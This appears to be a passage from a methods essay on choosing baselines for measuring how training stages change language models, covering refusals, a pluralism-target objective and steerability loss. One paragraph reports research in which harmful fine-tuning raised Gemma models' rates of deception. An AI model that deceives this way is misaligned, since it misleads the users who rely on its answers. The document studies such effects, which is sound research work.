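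These differences depend on the order of the stages. In the example with two overlapping kinds of safety training, the one that came first would get credit for 78 points and the other for 2. Reversing the order would reverse the credit, although the final model might be the same. A stage with a small difference may therefore be effective but redundant with an earlier stage. A matched control is also needed to tell whether a difference comes from the content of the stage or just from more training.

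The preceding checkpoint isn't always the obvious one, as with Olmo 3's Instruct model, whose fine-tuning started from a Think model.

### Baselines for what pretraining contributed

All the baselines so far share their pretraining with the tuned model, so none of them can show what pretraining contributed. Researchers can test this by retraining on altered data or, with less compute, by swapping instruction datasets between existing base models, as the previous section described. Retraining gives the most direct answer, but most researchers only have the compute for a few runs of a fairly small model, and the result may not hold for larger ones.

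Retraining also requires deciding what to replace the removed data with. A developer who wants to know the effect of the assistant conversations in midtraining could replace them with ordinary web pages, replace them with conversations between people, or train for less time. Each option creates a different counterfactual. If the model became worse at answering questions when web pages replaced the assistant conversations, but not when conversations between people did, the benefit probably came from dialogue in general and not from the assistant's style.

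Models trained only on text from before a certain date are a cheaper baseline when suitable ones already exist. For example, LLaMA 1 was trained on text from before ChatGPT's release and still produced refusals, which showed that a base model can learn to refuse without text from ChatGPT.

LLaMA 1 is much less useful for measuring how much chatbot text affected a newer model. Gemma 2, for example, has a different architecture, different filters and a different corpus beyond the chatbot text, so the gap between the two models' refusal rates reflects all of these differences. An early cut-off date also doesn't remove human writing about AI. People had been discussing HAL 9000 for half a century before ChatGPT, and a model can pick up expectations about machines from that discussion.

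A series of otherwise identical models, each trained on a different year's text, would be a better test. Chatbot text would be the likely cause if refusals stayed flat until 2022 and then rose steeply, but probably not if they had been rising steadily since 2013. Thomas and colleagues' yearly models form such a series, but they may be too small to respond sensibly to a harmful request. A jump in one year could also come from a change in the crawler, as in 2017. Adding chatbot text to an older corpus and retraining would be a more direct test.

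### Measuring a change and judging it

A change's distance from a baseline doesn't determine whether it is good or bad. The bad medical advice did harm because people with chest pain need urgent care. The starting model is not a standard for good advice, since it recommended urgent care in only 29% of the emergencies. The researchers counted set phrases and may have missed some recommendations, but a doctor would hardly accept that rate as a goal. Training that left the model unchanged would have preserved this failure to recommend urgent care.

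EMERGE also reports that harmful training raised Gemma 3 12B's rate of deception on the deception questions by 35 percentage points on average, and Gemma 4 31B's by only 12. Gemma 4 was still the more deceptive of the two after the training, at roughly 83% compared with 75%, because it started at 70% and Gemma 3 started at 40%. Comparing only the increases makes Gemma 4 seem far more robust. A researcher studying how harmful training spreads needs the change, but someone choosing between the finished models needs the final rate.

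A human reference distribution is the right standard when the question is whether a model can stand in for people. But the comparison holds only the questions constant, so a gap between a tuned model and a survey doesn't show which stage of training caused it. The survey also has to cover a named population and be repeated as opinions change. And developers often don't want a model to match people. Participants in psychology experiments misjudge probabilities and hold grudges. A simulated participant should do the same, but an assistant giving financial advice should not.

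### Setting a target distribution

The other option is to decide in advance what the model should do. Dierking and colleagues propose a "pluralism target" for questions that people can reasonably answer from different perspectives. The developer sets a distribution q, which gives the share of responses that should express each perspective. Training then adds another penalty to the usual objective:

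maximise E[r] − β · KL(π‖π_ref) − λ · KL(p‖q)

Here p is the share of the model's responses that express each perspective, and λ controls how strongly training pulls these shares towards the target. The paper uses different symbols for the two strengths, but the objective is the same. For a single prompt, the best shares are

p\*(s) ∝ p_RLHF(s)^(1−α) · q(s)^α, with α = λ / (λ + β)

where s is a perspective and p_RLHF(s) is the share it would have without the new penalty. The result is a compromise between ordinary RLHF and the target. Suppose ordinary RLHF would produce 95% individualist answers and 5% collectivist ones, which is a ratio of 19 to 1, and the target is an even split. If λ equals β, the ratio becomes √19, or about 4.4 to 1, so the split is 81 to 19. With λ nine times as large as β, it is 57 to 43.

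Dierking and colleagues prove that the penalty changes only how often each perspective appears. Within each perspective, the responses keep the proportions that ordinary RLHF would give them. The method can therefore restore a missing side of a debate but not variety within a side. If RLHF has reduced each side to one stock argument, the new model will still give just those two arguments, in the right proportions.

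In the practical version, a language model rates where each response falls on a seven-point scale between two opposing values, and training compares the pooled ratings from all relevant questions with the target. Pooling makes the target easier to meet, because a model could produce an even split by always taking the individualist side on half of the questions and the collectivist side on the other half, without offering both views on any question. The paper describes the pooled version as arguably more natural, because users care about the mix of perspectives across many conversations rather than getting a different answer each time they repeat a question. That is reasonable for small everyday choices, but less so for a contested political question that millions of people ask.

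The evidence so far is preliminary. In two tests, the method moved a model's answers closer to the target on one cultural dimension while a reward pushed the model to one side of another dimension. Both tests used Llama3-8B-SFT as the "base policy", but it had already been through supervised fine-tuning, so its initial mix of perspectives wasn't that of a pretrained model.

The mathematics works for any q, and the paper leaves open how to choose one. A developer could use the shares in a national survey, an even split, or the base model's own proportions. The last option would keep whatever balance the crawler, filters and source weights happened to produce, and a developer who prefers it needs to justify it like any other.

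### Narrow defaults and lost steerability

Tuning can take away abilities that a target for a model's default answers doesn't cover. Dierking and colleagues distinguish default collapse, in which a model nearly always gives one perspective when the prompt doesn't ask for any, from a loss of steerability, in which it can no longer take another perspective on request. An assistant that suggests recipes with meat but switches as soon as someone mentions being vegan has a narrow default and is still steerable. If it kept suggesting meat after that, vegans couldn't use its recipes.

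To measure steerability, the researchers used questions with two possible answers, one for each side of a cultural value. They asked the model each question twice, telling it to answer from one side and then from the other. A question counted as steerable only if the model followed both instructions. Llama 3.1 did so on 88% of the questions before supervised fine-tuning towards one side, and on 0.9% afterwards. The fine-tuned model gave the trained side's answer whatever the instructions. If it had been answering at random, it would have scored 25%.

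The researchers also tested whether the model could still recognize which answer belonged to which side. Recognition fell from 76% to 11%, so most of the failures don't look like refusals to cooperate. They then trained the model briefly on questions of this kind. Recognition and steerability both rose above 90%, while the model largely kept its new default. The quick recovery suggests that fine-tuning had made the other perspective hard to reach without erasing it. However, the recognition questions were worded much like the steering instructions, so some of the recovery may come from practice on a similar task.

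The loss was smaller when the model answered in its own words. On a scale where 4 is balanced and 7 is full compliance, its answers scored 5.1 when it had to take the side opposed to its training, down from 6.3. So a model that almost never picked the requested option could still argue for that side to some extent. The 0.9% fairly describes the multiple-choice results, but it overstates the loss for someone asking for an essay.

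Many before-and-after comparisons use only neutral prompts, so they can't show whether tuning changed a model's default or removed an ability. Two tuned models may give the same one-sided answers when nobody asks for a perspective, even though only one of them can still argue another side when asked. To see the difference, a researcher has to test the earlier and later checkpoints with both neutral prompts and explicit requests for a perspective.

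The 88% is a baseline only for what this added round of training removed. Measuring what all of tuning removed would require testing the base model, which may fail simply because it hasn't learned to follow instructions. Giving it examples of each perspective would be fairer. Dierking and colleagues cite earlier work in which released instruction-tuned models were less steerable than their base models across a broad range of tasks.

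### Which baseline answers which question

| Question | Baseline | What it holds fixed | Cost | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What did all later training do to this checkpoint? | The base model it started from | Everything before the base checkpoint | Almost nothing if the developer has released it | Which ingredient was responsible, or what pretraining contributed |
| What did one stage of tuning add? | The checkpoint just before that stage | All earlier training | Almost nothing if the developer has released it | Which part of the stage mattered, or what it would have done in another order |
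| What did the content of the tuning data do? | The same starting model, tuned in the same way on other content | Starting point, format, amount of training and settings | At least one more run, and preferably several seeds | The effect compared with no tuning, unless the starting model is tested too |
| What did safety training add to an assistant? | A helpful-only model from the same developer | Pretraining and most of the tuning | An extra tuned model, which only the developer can make | How much earlier data had already encouraged refusals |
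| What did certain pretraining data contribute? | A model retrained with that data replaced, then tuned in the same way | The rest of the corpus and the tuning | Very high | Whether the result holds for larger models or other replacement data |
| Can a behaviour arise without chatbot text? | A model trained only on text from before ChatGPT | Only the absence of chatbot text | Low if such a model exists | How much chatbot text changed a newer model |
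| Has the model lost a perspective, or only stopped giving it by default? | The earlier checkpoint, with neutral prompts and explicit requests | All earlier training and the questions | A second set of prompts | Whether the new default is a good one |
| Does the model respond as people do? | Responses from a named population | The questions | A survey or experiment | Which stage caused a difference, or whether the model should match people |
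| Does the model behave as it should? | A target that the developer has set and justified in advance | The standard for judging every version | Agreement on the target | What caused the model to miss it |
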